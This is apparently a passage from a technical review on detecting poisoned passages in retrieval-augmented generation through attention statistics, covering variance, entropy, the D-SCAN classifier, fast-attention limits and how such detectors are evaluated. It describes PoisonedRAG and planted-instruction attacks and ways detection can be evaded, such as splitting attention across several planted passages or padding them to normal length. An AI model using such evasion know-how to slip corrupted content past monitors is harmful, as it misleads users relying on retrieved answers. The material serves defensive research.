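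### Attention variance

The last step measures how unequal the shares are. Attention variance is the average squared distance from an equal share:

Var = (1/k) Σ_t (NPAS(z_t) − 100/k)².

For example, suppose one of ten passages has an NPAS of 28% and the other nine have 8% each. The first is 18 percentage points above the equal share, and the others are 2 points below it. The variance is therefore

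(18² + 9 × 2²) / 10 = (324 + 36) / 10 = 36.

If all ten passages had 10%, the variance would be 0.

A general formula for a single outlier follows from the definition by simple arithmetic; it is not a result from the literature. Let one passage exceed the equal share by x percentage points, and let the other k − 1 passages lose the same amount each. Each of them is then x/(k − 1) points below the equal share, and

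Var = (1/k) · [x² + (k − 1) · (x/(k − 1))²]
= (1/k) · x² · k/(k − 1)
= x²/(k − 1).

With x = 18 and k = 10, this again gives 324/9 = 36.

Because x is squared, doubling a passage's excess quadruples the variance. An excess of 9 points gives a variance of only 9, so moderate differences between clean passages raise the variance far less than one dominant passage does.

The formula also makes a threshold easier to interpret. The AV Filter normally acts above a variance of 26.2, which Choudhary and colleagues estimated from clean retrieved sets. A lone outlier among ten passages reaches this threshold at x = √(26.2 × 9) ≈ 15.4, or an NPAS of about 25.4%. With five passages, it reaches the threshold at x ≈ 10.2, or an NPAS of 30.2%. A defender who changes the number of passages should therefore re-estimate the threshold.

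Some statistical software divides by k − 1 instead of k when it computes a variance, which would give 40 instead of 36 in the example. The defender has to use the same convention when setting the threshold and when scoring new retrieved sets.

Several corrupted passages can weaken the signal even if they draw the same extra attention in total as one. If m of the k passages are each x points above the equal share and the rest split the loss equally, the variance is m·x²/(k − m). For example, if two planted passages split the earlier excess of 18 points, each has 19%, each of the eight clean passages has 7.75%, and the variance falls from 36 to 20.25.

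### Passage attention entropy

Ren and colleagues measure inequality with Shannon entropy, which is highest when all shares are equal. They first convert the densities into shares that add up to 1:

w_t = Density(z_t) / Σ_i Density(z_i).

The passage attention entropy is then

H = −Σ_t w_t ln w_t.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Ten equal shares give H = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. For one share of 0.28 and nine of 0.08, the entropy is

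H = −0.28 ln 0.28 − 9 × 0.08 ln 0.08 ≈ 2.17 nats.

If one passage received all the attention, the entropy would be 0, so low entropy, like high variance, is a possible sign of an attack. Ren and colleagues call the fall in entropy attention collapse. That is a strong term for the fall from 2.30 to 2.17 in this example, but the attention in a real attack may be more concentrated.

When the shares are nearly equal, the two statistics contain almost the same information. A standard approximation, with the variance in squared percentage points, gives

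H ≈ ln k − k² · Var / 20,000.

For k = 10 and a variance of 36, it gives about 2.12 nats. The differences are clearer when the shares are less even. The table compares several invented sets of ten retrieved passages, with both statistics computed from the same shares.

| Shares of attention | Highest share | Variance | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passages at 10% | 10% | 0 | 2.30 |
| One at 28%, nine at 8% | 28% | 36 | 2.17 |
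| Two at 19%, eight at 7.75% | 19% | 20.25 | 2.22 |
| Nine at 11.1%, one at 0% | 11.1% | 11.1 | 2.20 |
| Five at 16%, five at 4% | 16% | 36 | 2.11 |

The set with one ignored passage has nearly the same entropy as the set with one dominant passage, but less than a third of its variance. Variance therefore separates these two cases better, which matters because a retriever can easily return one useless passage.

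Neither statistic works well for the last set. It could come from a clean retrieval with five relevant and five irrelevant passages, yet its variance equals that of the set with one dominant passage, and its lower entropy would make it look even more suspicious. The highest share would separate the two sets easily, since it is 16% in the last set and 28% in the set with one dominant passage. A detector that used only the highest share would ignore the rest of the distribution, but it would more closely match the argument that one corrupted passage outweighs all the others.

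### Combining the statistics in a trained classifier

D-SCAN's features include entropy, variance and density. Passage-level features describe how attention is divided among passages, and token-level features describe how it is divided among individual tokens. Ren and colleagues give the full list only in their published code.

Token-level and passage-level entropy can give different results. Suppose ten clean passages each mention Barcelona, and the model attends mostly to those mentions. The token-level entropy is low because the attention is concentrated on a few tokens, but the passage-level entropy is high because the passages receive nearly equal shares. If the model instead attends mainly to a few words in one planted passage, both entropies are low.

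D-SCAN combines the features with a linear classifier, which in general computes a weighted sum:

s = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_n f_n,

where f₁ to f_n are the features and training sets the constant b and the weights w₁ to w_n. The classifier flags a retrieved set when s exceeds a cutoff. Because the score is a plain sum, a user can see how much each feature contributed. The classifier cannot by itself learn a rule such as "low passage-level entropy matters only when token-level entropy is also low", unless one of the features already expresses it.

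Ren and colleagues tested whether both levels are necessary by removing each in turn. Removing either one made detection worse on all three question sets: 2Wiki, HotpotQA and Musique, which also requires facts from several passages. They conclude that the passage-level features are more important. However, removing the token-level features worsened detection more on HotpotQA, so the conclusion is less general than they suggest.

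D-SCAN's features use the attention from all ten sampled answers to a question. Using ten answers reduces the effect of chance on the features but takes much more computation than using one. D-SCAN can also work with a single answer, but less accurately.

### What does each design need, and what can it locate?

Detection by attention variance requires very little data. A defender who knows that one of two retrieved sets is corrupted can guess which one by comparing their variances. To judge a single set, the defender needs some clean retrieved sets to estimate a threshold. The defender doesn't need examples of attacks, which is useful because a defender rarely knows what the next attack will look like.

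D-SCAN needs correctly labeled clean and corrupted sets. Ren and colleagues could easily create these by replacing two of five clean passages with PoisonedRAG passages. An operator could do the same, but the classifier might then learn features specific to that setup. The planted passages in Ren and colleagues' sets all came from the same attack and made up 40% of the retrieved passages, compared with 10% in Choudhary and colleagues' main experiments. A planted instruction or a single corrupted passage among ten could produce a different attention pattern.

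Training can correct for some weaknesses of a single statistic. In the examples above, five relevant passages and one dominant passage gave the same variance, so variance alone cannot distinguish them. A classifier with several features could learn to do so if its training data contained enough clean sets of this type.

The variance is one number for the whole set, so it can indicate that the set contains a corrupted passage but not which one it is. The AV Filter first removes the passage with the highest NPAS value, because that passage is the most likely to be corrupted. This requires no labels but relies on the corrupted passage attracting more attention than every clean one.

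The classifier in D-SCAN also gives only one score per retrieved set. Ren and colleagues claim that their method can locate the planted passage too, presumably by comparing the passages' attention densities, but they report only how well it detects corrupted sets, not how often it finds the right passage. Their experiments would require it to find two passages, and ranking passages by density does not show how many of them are planted.

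### Why fast attention does not return the weights

Both designs assume that the defender can obtain the attention weights. This may be hard even for someone who runs an open model, because the programs that run such models usually avoid storing the attention weights after computing them.

Basic attention writes the full weight matrix to GPU memory. The matrix grows with the square of the text's length, because every token has a weight for every earlier token. Volodichev and colleagues estimate that it takes about a gigabyte for one layer with 32 heads and a text of 4,000 tokens. At 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, it takes tens of gigabytes.

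FlashAttention, a faster method, gives the same output without storing this matrix. It processes the input tokens in blocks and keeps only running results. The earlier three-token example, with match scores of 1 for "five", 2 for "3" and 0 for "towers", shows how this works.

- The first block contains "five" and "3". The method adds their exponentials, 2.72 + 7.39 = 10.11, and starts a running sum of the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its exponential. At this point, the weight of "3" would be 7.39/10.11 ≈ 0.73.
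- The second block contains "towers". Its exponential is 1, so the total becomes 11.11, and the method adds the third value vector to the running sum.
- After the last block, the method divides the running sum by 11.11 to get the head's output.

The correct weight of "3" is 7.39/11.11 ≈ 0.67, but the method never stores it because the total of 11.11 is available only at the end, after the individual match scores have been discarded. Practical versions also subtract the highest score so far before taking exponentials, which prevents very large numbers without changing the result.

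Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) note in *OrigaMI* that methods of this type are the default in vLLM and SGLang, two programs that serve language models to many users. The Hugging Face library that Choudhary and colleagues used has several fast implementations, one of which is the default, according to its documentation (*Attention backends*). Its attention functions must return the head's output, but returning the weights is optional.

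For short passages, a defender can switch to basic attention. With a 700-token prompt, 32 heads per layer and two bytes per weight, the attention matrices take about 31 megabytes per layer, or 1 gigabyte for all 32 layers. A graphics processor that can run the model will probably have room for this, but long documents need a different solution.

### Computing the scores without the full matrix

NPAS uses only the attention weights from the answer's tokens to the passages. Most of the attention matrix holds weights between prompt tokens, which the detector does not need, so Volodichev and colleagues process the prompt with ordinary fast attention and compute statistics only for the answer.

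They also show that some statistics are much easier to compute than others. A running sum can track the attention on any fixed block of tokens while FlashAttention runs normally. They use this to measure the attention on the whole prompt, but it also works for a single passage. Ten passages would need ten running sums per answer token and head, which is enough to calculate NPAS with α = ∞.

A small α takes more computation because the detector has to know the total c_j for every token before it can choose the highest. Each answer token's weights have their own final divisor, which is known only after the last block. The program can save that divisor, but it then has to calculate all the match scores again to recover the weights. In tests on single attention layers, Volodichev and colleagues found that the statistics that don't need this second pass added 1–30% to the computing time. With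 the second pass included, the increase was 16–87%.

The slowdown is smaller for a complete model, because attention is only part of the computation. Computing all the statistics for five published detectors added 16% to the running time of Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, with 2,000 tokens of text and 1.4% with 35,000. On one sample with 785 answer tokens in a text of 7,200 tokens, the new method added 53 milliseconds, compared with 501 for storing the weights in the usual way. The software needs the finished answer as input and cannot yet collect the statistics while the model generates it.

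Blum and colleagues offer another solution, a modified version of FlashAttention that returns only the weights above a threshold τ during generation. Because the weights for one answer token in one head add up to 1, at most 1/τ weights can exceed the threshold. With τ = 0.01, each head returns at most 100 weights per answer token, regardless of the text's length.

They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, 16,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. The average time per output token rose by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% when they recalculated the weights separately. The list suits a detector that looks for a few strong weights in particular heads. It suits NPAS less well, because a token that receives a weight of 0.004 in every head would never appear in a list with τ = 0.01, even though its average would be high.

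### Closed models need a stand-in

A defender can't read attention weights from a company's model that returns only text. For GPT-4o, Choudhary and colleagues computed the attention scores with Mistral 7B instead. The open model can process the same passages and question, and the defender can then remove a suspicious passage before GPT-4o writes the final answer.

A stand-in model may not react to an attack as the target model does. With passages from Google, one planted instruction succeeded against GPT-4o for 33.0% of the NQ questions and against Mistral for 24.6%. If both models received the same retrieved sets, the instruction must have succeeded against GPT-4o but not Mistral for at least 8.4% of the questions. When Mistral writes its own correct answer, its attention may go mainly to the clean passages and not reveal the passage that misled GPT-4o.

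The stand-in can also process the closed model's finished answer instead of generating its own. Volodichev and colleagues did this by giving Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters the source text together with another model's answer. The attention scores then relate to the answer the user would receive. The smallest model took less than a tenth of a second to process a 2,000-token text, so this step can add little delay. But a defender must first obtain the possibly corrupted answer, and Volodichev and colleagues warn that a small stand-in may miss evidence that a larger model would use.

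Their detectors use similar attention statistics but would need new training to defend against corrupted passages, because they were trained to recognise answers that the supplied text does not support. If a planted passage states that three towers are finished, the supplied text supports the answer "3", so the detectors should accept it.

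## How is a detector of corrupted passages tested?

To test a detection score, researchers need retrieved sets that they know to be clean or corrupted. They usually create the corrupted sets by planting corrupted passages in clean sets. Each question then has a clean set and a corrupted set, and a good detector should give the corrupted set the higher score.

### Planting passages in clean retrieved sets

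Choudhary and colleagues follow a procedure from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The attacker writes a few passages and chooses their positions in the retrieved set, and each planted passage pushes out a clean one.

The procedure therefore assumes that the corrupted passages have been retrieved. Xiang and colleagues consider this assumption conservative because a real attacker would first have to get the passages retrieved. However, the test may also include passages that a real retriever would have left out.

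The code for the PoisonedRAG attack puts a copy of the question in front of each false account, which helps the passage get retrieved. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined the test data of 21 published evaluations of defences and found that Choudhary and colleagues' PoisonedRAG passages lack this copy. They also had a retriever choose five passages from a set of ten NQ passages, five of which were planted. On average it chose 4.79 planted passages when these began with the question and 2.40 when they did not, which is about what a random choice would give. A system that ran its own retrieval would therefore probably retrieve Choudhary and colleagues' passages less often than those of the original attack.

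Rewriting a passage to avoid detection can also make it harder to retrieve. Kumar and Sahaym removed the copied question from planted medical passages and padded them to a normal length. The retriever returned only 18% of the edited passages, but their detector, which does not use attention, missed all of those returned.

*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) includes retrieval in its test. It runs 50 questions against a clean corpus and the same 50 against a corpus in which 30% of the documents contain planted falsehoods. A sample counts as poisoned if the attacker changed the document that belongs to the question, even if the retriever never returned that document. The detector can therefore be penalized for missing a text it never received. Reporting the retrieval rate separately and judging the detector only on the passages the retriever returned would be clearer.

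### Two test designs

Choudhary and colleagues and Ren and colleagues built quite different tests:

| | Choudhary and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | RealtimeQA, its multiple-choice form, NQ, HotpotQA | 2Wiki, HotpotQA, Musique |
| Source of passages | Google Search; Wikipedia for HotpotQA and a second NQ test | Wikipedia as of 2018 |
| Test questions per set | 100 | 2,412 to 12,576 |
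| Passages per question | 10 | 5 |
| Planted passages | 1 in the main tests | 2 |
| Attacks | One planted instruction, four kinds of false content | PoisonedRAG |
| Detector | Attention variance, without training | Trained linear classifier |

RealtimeQA tests reliance on the passages more strictly than NQ, because a model may be able to answer NQ questions without them. In RealtimeQA's multiple-choice form, a model can guess the correct answer or the attacker's target by chance.

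Ren and colleagues test D-SCAN on one clean and one corrupted retrieved set for each question, so half of the sets are corrupted. D-SCAN judges each set by itself.

### The distinguishability game

Choudhary and colleagues define stealth through a game between an attacker and a defender, which they call the Stealth Attack Distinguishability Game. A neutral arbiter runs it in four steps:

1. The arbiter picks a question and a target answer, and retrieves the clean set.
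2. The attacker writes up to ⌊ε·k⌋ passages. The arbiter adds them to the corpus and retrieves again, which gives the corrupted set.
3. The arbiter shows the defender the question and both sets in random order.
4. The defender names the set it takes to be corrupted, and wins if it is right.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. The advantage measures the distance from guessing:

Advantage = |P(defender wins) − 1/2|.

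A defender who wins 80% of the games has an advantage of 0.30, and one who always wins has the maximum of 0.50. An attack is τ-stealthy if no efficient defender has an advantage above τ. "Efficient" here means that the defender's computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. A perfectly stealthy attack has τ = 0, so no efficient defender can do better than a coin toss.

Because the definition covers all efficient defenders, an experiment can refute the claim that an attack is stealthy but can't prove it. If a detector that compares attention variances wins 80% of the games, the attack is not 0.2-stealthy. If it wins only 50%, a different detector might still find the attack easily.

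Because the advantage is an absolute value, it also doesn't show whether the defender did better or worse than chance. A defender who wins only 20% of the games has an advantage of 0.30, the same as one who wins 80%. The first could match the second by reversing every guess, but wouldn't know to do so without labelled examples, so the win rate is more informative than the advantage.

### In use, there is only one set

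The game is easier than detection in a working system, where the defender has no clean copy of the retrieved set to compare against and must rely on a threshold. The two sets in the game normally share nine of their ten passages, so most of what makes a question unusual affects both variances, whereas a threshold has to work for every question.

The following table has five invented questions. The AV Filter uses its normal threshold of 26.2 and may remove one passage.

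| Question | Variance, clean / corrupted | Unfiltered answer under attack | Removed from clean set | Removed from corrupted set | Filtered answer, clean / under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 60 | Target | Nothing | Planted passage | Right / right |
| B | 12 / 20 | Target | Nothing | Nothing | Right / target |
| C | 22 / 50 | Target | Nothing | Planted passage | Wrong / wrong |
| D | 40 / 30 | Target | Clean passage | Clean passage | Right / target |
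| E | 15 / 10 | Right | Nothing | Nothing | Right / right |

In the game, the defender wins on both questions B and C because the corrupted set has the higher variance each time. But C's clean set has a variance of 22, while B's corrupted set has a variance of 20, so any threshold low enough to flag B's corrupted set also flags C's clean one.

### What each measure counts

The usual measures answer different questions about the same results:

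| Measure | Question it answers | Result for A to E |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption identification rate (CIR) | If the attack worked without a defence, does the corrupted set have the higher variance? | A, B and C out of A to D: 0.75 |
| Detection accuracy | If the attack worked without a defence, does the filter remove the planted passage? | A and C out of A to D: 0.50 |
| False positive rate | Does the filter remove anything from a clean set? | D out of five: 0.20 |
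| AUC | Does a random corrupted set have a higher variance than a random clean one? | 18 of 25 combinations: 0.72 |
| F1 | At this threshold, how good are the alarms, counting both misses and false alarms? | 0.67 |
| Clean accuracy | Is the answer right without an attack? | Four out of five: 80% |
| Robust accuracy | Is the answer right under attack? | A and E: 40% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Does the answer under attack contain the target? | B and D: 40%; without the filter: 80% |

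Random guessing gives an average CIR of 0.5. Its detection accuracy is only 10%, because it removes one of ten passages and only one is planted. The two measures therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also has a chance level of 0.5. It compares every corrupted set with every clean set, including those for other questions, so unlike CIR, it is affected by differences between questions. It needs no threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores.

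F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of corrupted sets that raise an alarm:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

In the example, the filter raises four alarms, three of them on corrupted sets, so precision is 0.75. It catches three of the five corrupted sets, so recall is 0.60, and F1 is about 0.67. The alarm on D's corrupted set counts as a success here, although the filter then removes the wrong passage.

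Flagging all ten sets would also give an F1 of 0.67, with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1. This baseline matters for Ren and colleagues' balanced pairs, where asking Llama 3.1 8B to detect poisoning gave an F1 of 0.68 on 2Wiki but an AUC of 0.54, close to chance. A detector can also have a lower F1 than this baseline even though its alarms are far more reliable. *RAGuard* (2026) reports a text classifier with a precision of 0.85 on NQ, a recall of 0.23 and an AUC of 0.69, but its F1 is only 0.36.

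The last three measures concern answers. Choudhary and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains an accepted form of the right answer and does not contain the target. Robust accuracy and ASR may not add up to 100%, because an answer can be wrong without containing the target. This happens in C, where the filter removes the planted passage but the model still can't answer the question from the clean passages. In D, the filter removes a passage from the clean set without harming the answer. Because such false positives can be harmless, Choudhary and colleagues accept more of them to avoid missing attacks.

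Papers can use the same name for different measures. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) defines detection accuracy as the share of all texts that the detector classifies correctly. The ten sets in the example contain 100 passages, five of them planted. The filter misses three planted passages and removes two clean ones, so its accuracy by this definition is 95%. A filter that never removed anything would also score 95%. Counting passages instead of sets also changes the false positive rate, from one in five clean sets to two in 95 clean passages, or about 2%.

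### Counting only the attacks that worked

CIR and detection accuracy leave out attacks that failed against the undefended system. There is a good reason for this, since a filter doesn't need to stop an attack that changes nothing. But the game has no such rule, so CIR is not quite the defender's chance of winning:

P(win) = P(attack works) · CIR + P(attack fails) · P(win | attack fails).

Suppose an attack works for 20% of the questions, the CIR is 0.90, and the defender wins 55% of the games in which the attack failed. The overall win rate is then 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.62. The advantage is 0.12, whereas the CIR alone would suggest 0.40. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting results for all attacks together and for successful and failed attacks separately.

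The restriction also makes comparisons harder. On RealtimeQA, for example, planted instructions worked against Llama 2 about five times as often as PoisonedRAG passages did. The two identification rates therefore come from largely different questions, so a difference between the rates could reflect the questions as well as the attacks.

### Sampling error

A rate measured on n independent questions has a standard error of

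SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true rate. For 100 questions and a rate of 50%, this is 5 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%. For a rate of 90%, the standard error is 3 points. The tests by Ren and colleagues are much more precise in this respect, with a standard error of at most about 1 point even for their smallest question set.

Rates that count only successful attacks are often based on far fewer than 100 questions. PoisonedRAG passages succeeded on about 6 to 11 of the 100 NQ questions, depending on which of the four open models answered. With ten successful attacks, the standard error of such a rate can reach 16 percentage points.

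The formula is unreliable for such small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are generally much too small with fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if a detector identifies ten out of ten corrupted sets, the estimated standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. The exact binomial method, a standard alternative, gives a 95% interval from 69% to 100%.

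Choudhary and colleagues average most results over five random seeds, but repeating a test on the same 100 questions may reduce the uncertainty less than testing 500 different questions would. If the answers to each question were independent across seeds, the standard error for a rate of 50% would fall from 5 to 2.2 points. If all five answers to a question always agreed, it would stay at 5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends treating related questions as clusters and reports that this can more than triple the standard error. The largest standard deviation between seeds that Choudhary and colleagues report, 3.78 points for robust accuracy, does not include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

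When two defences are tested on the same questions, comparing them question by question can be more precise than comparing their separate error bars. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, only filter X is right on 8, only filter Y is right on 2, and the filters agree on the other 90. Filter X then scores 6 points higher, with a standard error of about 3.1 points. If the filters had been tested on different sets of questions, the standard error could have been as high as 7.1 points.

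### Rare attacks and fixed thresholds

Results on balanced pairs of corrupted and clean sets don't show what share of a detector's alarms would be correct when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of corrupted sets and flags 10% of clean ones. If half the sets are corrupted, 90% of its alarms are correct. But if an attacker targets only one in 1,000 queries, 100,000 queries produce 90 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than 1% are correct. F1 falls from 0.90 to about 0.02, while AUC and the false positive rate stay the same.

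How much this matters depends on what an alarm does. If an alarm blocked the answer, the detector in this example would be almost unusable. The AV Filter only removes a passage, so an operator can tolerate many more false alarms, as long as the remaining passages still support the answer.

AUC can stay high even when the chosen threshold no longer works. Kumar and Sahaym padded planted medical passages to a normal length with shuffled words. Their detector still ranked most of the planted passages above the clean ones, with an AUC of 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of the planted passages because their scores fell below its threshold. With a new threshold that flagged 5% of clean passages, it would have missed 32.1%.

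Kumar and Sahaym ask researchers to report misses and false positives at the threshold they would use in practice. Twelve of the 21 evaluations Kumar and Sahaym examined, including Ren and colleagues', gave no false positive rate at such a threshold. Choudhary and colleagues reported one.

### Training and testing on the same attack

Ren and colleagues test D-SCAN on new questions but use the same attack as in training, PoisonedRAG, so the detector could still benefit from features specific to that attack's passages, possibly including their length. Kumar and Sahaym found that the clean passages in this test all have 100 words, while the planted ones have 119 to 162. Word count alone separates the two kinds with an AUC of 0.999.

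D-SCAN's features could reflect passage length, since passage density divides by the number of tokens and token-level entropy tends to rise with the number of tokens. This doesn't prove that D-SCAN relies on length. Cutting all passages to the same length and repeating the test would help settle the question.

Attention variance involves no training, so it can't learn such a shortcut. But the repeated false text in Choudhary and colleagues' PoisonedRAG passages could make them easier to detect. The AV Filter's threshold comes from clean RealtimeQA sets processed by Llama 2, a combination that Choudhary and colleagues also test. The other models and question sets are a better test of whether the threshold works elsewhere.

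A defence can look too strong even when it is tested against a varied collection of known attacks. Xiang and colleagues warn that attackers who know the defence have often broken systems that had withstood earlier attacks. Choudhary and colleagues include attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, but they test only 20 questions from each set because each question takes hours of computation. With so few questions, the standard error can reach 11 percentage points. They also give priority to questions on which earlier attacks had succeeded, so the results don't estimate the success rate for an ordinary question.

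## How far apart are clean and corrupted retrievals?

A defender using attention variance can identify the corrupted set after about four out of five successful attacks, but the rate ranges from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. Choudhary and colleagues had a defender play the distinguishability game by always naming the set with the higher variance. The defender's average corruption identification rate (CIR) was 0.78, counting only attacks that had worked against the undefended system. Guessing would give 0.50, so the defender's advantage against these attacks is 0.28 out of a possible 0.50.

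The average covers 72 rates, one for each combination of four open models, three question sets, two attacks and three values of α, the number of tokens counted in each passage. Each cell below gives the rate for the five most attended tokens (α = 5), then for all tokens (α = ∞). "MC" means the multiple-choice form.

| Model | RealtimeQA MC, instruction | RealtimeQA MC, PoisonedRAG | RealtimeQA, instruction | RealtimeQA, PoisonedRAG | NQ, instruction | NQ, PoisonedRAG |
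|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.79 / 0.48 | 0.54 / 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.82 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.66 / 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.87 | 0.83 / 0.68 | 0.41 / 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.47 / 0.80 | 0.75 / 0.89 | 0.65 / 0.87 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.63 / 0.79 |

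The published rates vary most by question set, averaging about 0.84 on both forms of RealtimeQA but only 0.68 on NQ. By model, they average 0.85 for Llama 2, 0.81 for Mistral, 0.75 for Llama 3.1 and 0.74 for the distilled DeepSeek model. The choice of α seems to matter less, with means of 0.77 for α = 5, 0.78 for α = 10 and 0.82 for all tokens. However, α affects the two attacks in opposite ways.

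Planted instructions are easier to identify than PoisonedRAG passages, with a mean of 0.84 compared with 0.73. This may be partly because the planted instruction repeats the question word for word, while the PoisonedRAG passages in this test do not. A model might attend to a copy of the question even if the rest of the passage had little effect on its answer. If so, attention variance might also work better against the original PoisonedRAG attack, which does copy the question.

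The mean gives every rate the same weight, although some rates come from far more successful attacks than others. Planted instructions succeeded against Llama 2 for 88 of 100 RealtimeQA questions, but against the distilled DeepSeek model for only 2.6 of 100 multiple-choice questions, so that model's rate of 0.95 is very uncertain. Weighting each rate by its number of successful attacks raises the mean for all tokens from 0.82 to 0.85. But about a third of those attacks are planted instructions against Llama 2, which followed such instructions unusually often.

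Choudhary and colleagues also plot the attention variances of clean and corrupted sets and call the result "clear separation". That is too strong for their results as a whole. Corrupted sets have a higher variance on average, but the two groups can still overlap a lot. If the difference in variance between a corrupted set and its clean counterpart followed a bell curve, a defender who named the right set at a rate of 0.99 would imply an average difference 2.3 standard deviations above zero. A rate of 0.78 would imply only 0.8, and the defender would name the wrong set in more than one game in five. Real differences are probably skewed, so these distances are only a rough guide.

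### Why is Natural Questions harder?

The weakest results are for PoisonedRAG passages on NQ. With α = 5, the rates range from 0.41 to 0.66, and their mean of 0.56 is hardly better than guessing. Few of these attacks succeeded, so some of this could be chance, and the 0.41 for Llama 3.1 is no real evidence that the signal is reversed.

Sampling error doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Planted instructions succeeded on 22 to 73 of the NQ questions, depending on the model. Their mean identification rate was 0.73 on NQ and 0.90 on the two forms of RealtimeQA.

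The clean passages are probably the main reason. In Choudhary and colleagues' measurements of the most attended tokens, the top token of a planted passage drew about as much attention on NQ as on the open form of RealtimeQA. But the top token of a clean passage drew more attention on NQ, 1.9 times as much with Mistral and 1.7 times as much with Llama 2.

An invented example shows how competition from a clean passage can reverse the result. Suppose one clean passage draws 3.5 units of attention and the other nine draw 1 unit each. Their shares are 28% and 8%, and the variance is 36. The attacker replaces one of the nine ordinary passages with a planted passage that draws 2 units. The shares are now 25.9% for the dominant clean passage, 14.8% for the planted one and 7.4% for each of the other eight, so the variance is

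(15.9² + 4.8² + 8 × 2.6²) / 10 ≈ 33.

The planted passage draws twice as much attention as an ordinary clean one, but the variance falls from 36 to 33, so the defender names the wrong set. If all ten clean passages had drawn 1 unit each, the same planted passage would have raised the variance from 0 to about 7.4, and the defender would have named the right set.

Choudhary and colleagues don't say why clean NQ passages draw attention less evenly. The reason may be that many NQ questions ask for a settled fact that one retrieved passage states directly, while others only mention the subject.

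Selecting only successful attacks may also matter. PoisonedRAG seldom works on NQ with passages from Google, and the few questions where it does work could be those with the weakest clean evidence. A planted passage would then not need to outweigh nine others that agree on the correct answer, so the argument from influence would give little reason to expect unusually concentrated attention.

### Could passage length explain the separation?

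The PoisonedRAG passages are about twice as long as the clean ones on every question set, nearly all because they repeat the false text. On RealtimeQA, a single copy would average about 195 characters, almost exactly the length of a clean passage. Choudhary and colleagues instead attribute the extra length to GPT-4o, which they say often needs more elaborate phrasing to mislead a model.

If attention were proportional to length, a PoisonedRAG passage on RealtimeQA would exceed an equal share by 8.4 percentage points, giving a variance of 8.4²/9 ≈ 7.8. That is less than a third of the AV Filter's threshold of 26.2, so length alone would rarely trigger the filter. But in the distinguishability game, the corrupted set only needs a higher variance than the clean one, so an extra 7.8 could decide many close cases.

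If length contributes to the separation, counting all tokens should help the defender when the planted passage is longer than the clean ones and hurt when it is shorter. The published rates follow this pattern. The table gives the mean CIR across the four models.

| Planted text | Length compared with clean passages | CIR, top five tokens | CIR, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, both forms of RealtimeQA | 2.0 times | 0.73 | 0.87 |
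| PoisonedRAG, NQ | 1.9 times | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Instruction, both forms of RealtimeQA | 1.0 times | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Instruction, NQ | 0.8 times | 0.78 | 0.66 |

Choudhary and colleagues argue that length does not explain the AV Filter's effectiveness, because planted passages are longer than clean ones in some tests and shorter in others. The results for planted instructions largely support them and show that length can't be the whole explanation. On RealtimeQA, these instructions are as long as the clean passages, yet counting all tokens still identifies 89% of the corrupted sets. On NQ, the instructions are shorter than the clean passages, and the rate is still above chance.

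Passage length may still partly explain the PoisonedRAG results. When the defender counts only the top five tokens, which removes most of the advantage of a long passage, the mean rate over all three question sets falls from 0.82 to 0.67, losing nearly half of its margin above guessing.

The repetition changed both the length and the number of key words, so the published rates cannot separate the effect of length on this drop from the effect of key words. Testing each PoisonedRAG passage with a single copy of the false text would largely remove the difference in length. Repeating the text of the clean passages as well would show how much the repetition itself contributes.

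Padding the shorter passages is another option, but the padding itself can affect a detector. Kumar and Sahaym lengthened planted medical passages and tested a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The detector missed 36% of the planted passages when the padding was ordinary sentences, but none when it was similar sentences with their words scrambled, because scrambled text is hard to predict. Padding could similarly draw or dilute a model's attention.

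Kumar and Sahaym's results also suggest that the outcome of a length test on one question set may not apply to others. Matching the lengths of planted and clean passages raised the miss rate of their detector, which does not use attention, by 98 percentage points on medical texts but by only 1 point on financial texts, where it relied mainly on the copied question.

### How well does D-SCAN separate the sets?

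Ren and colleagues report clearer separation with D-SCAN, their trained classifier, in tests where two of the five passages were planted. The table gives AUC and F1 for the full detector and several reduced versions. The last row is for Qwen2.5 7B, an open model that was prompted to detect poisoned passages without training for the task.

| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
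| D-SCAN, ten sampled answers | 0.934 / 0.858 | 0.833 / 0.778 | 0.906 / 0.836 |
| D-SCAN, one answer | 0.874 / 0.798 | 0.801 / 0.742 | 0.881 / 0.799 |
| Without passage-level features | 0.810 / 0.733 | 0.798 / 0.725 | 0.860 / 0.783 |
| Without token-level features | 0.862 / 0.788 | 0.746 / 0.687 | 0.867 / 0.791 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with a prompt | 0.854 / 0.851 | 0.788 / 0.759 | 0.850 / 0.831 |

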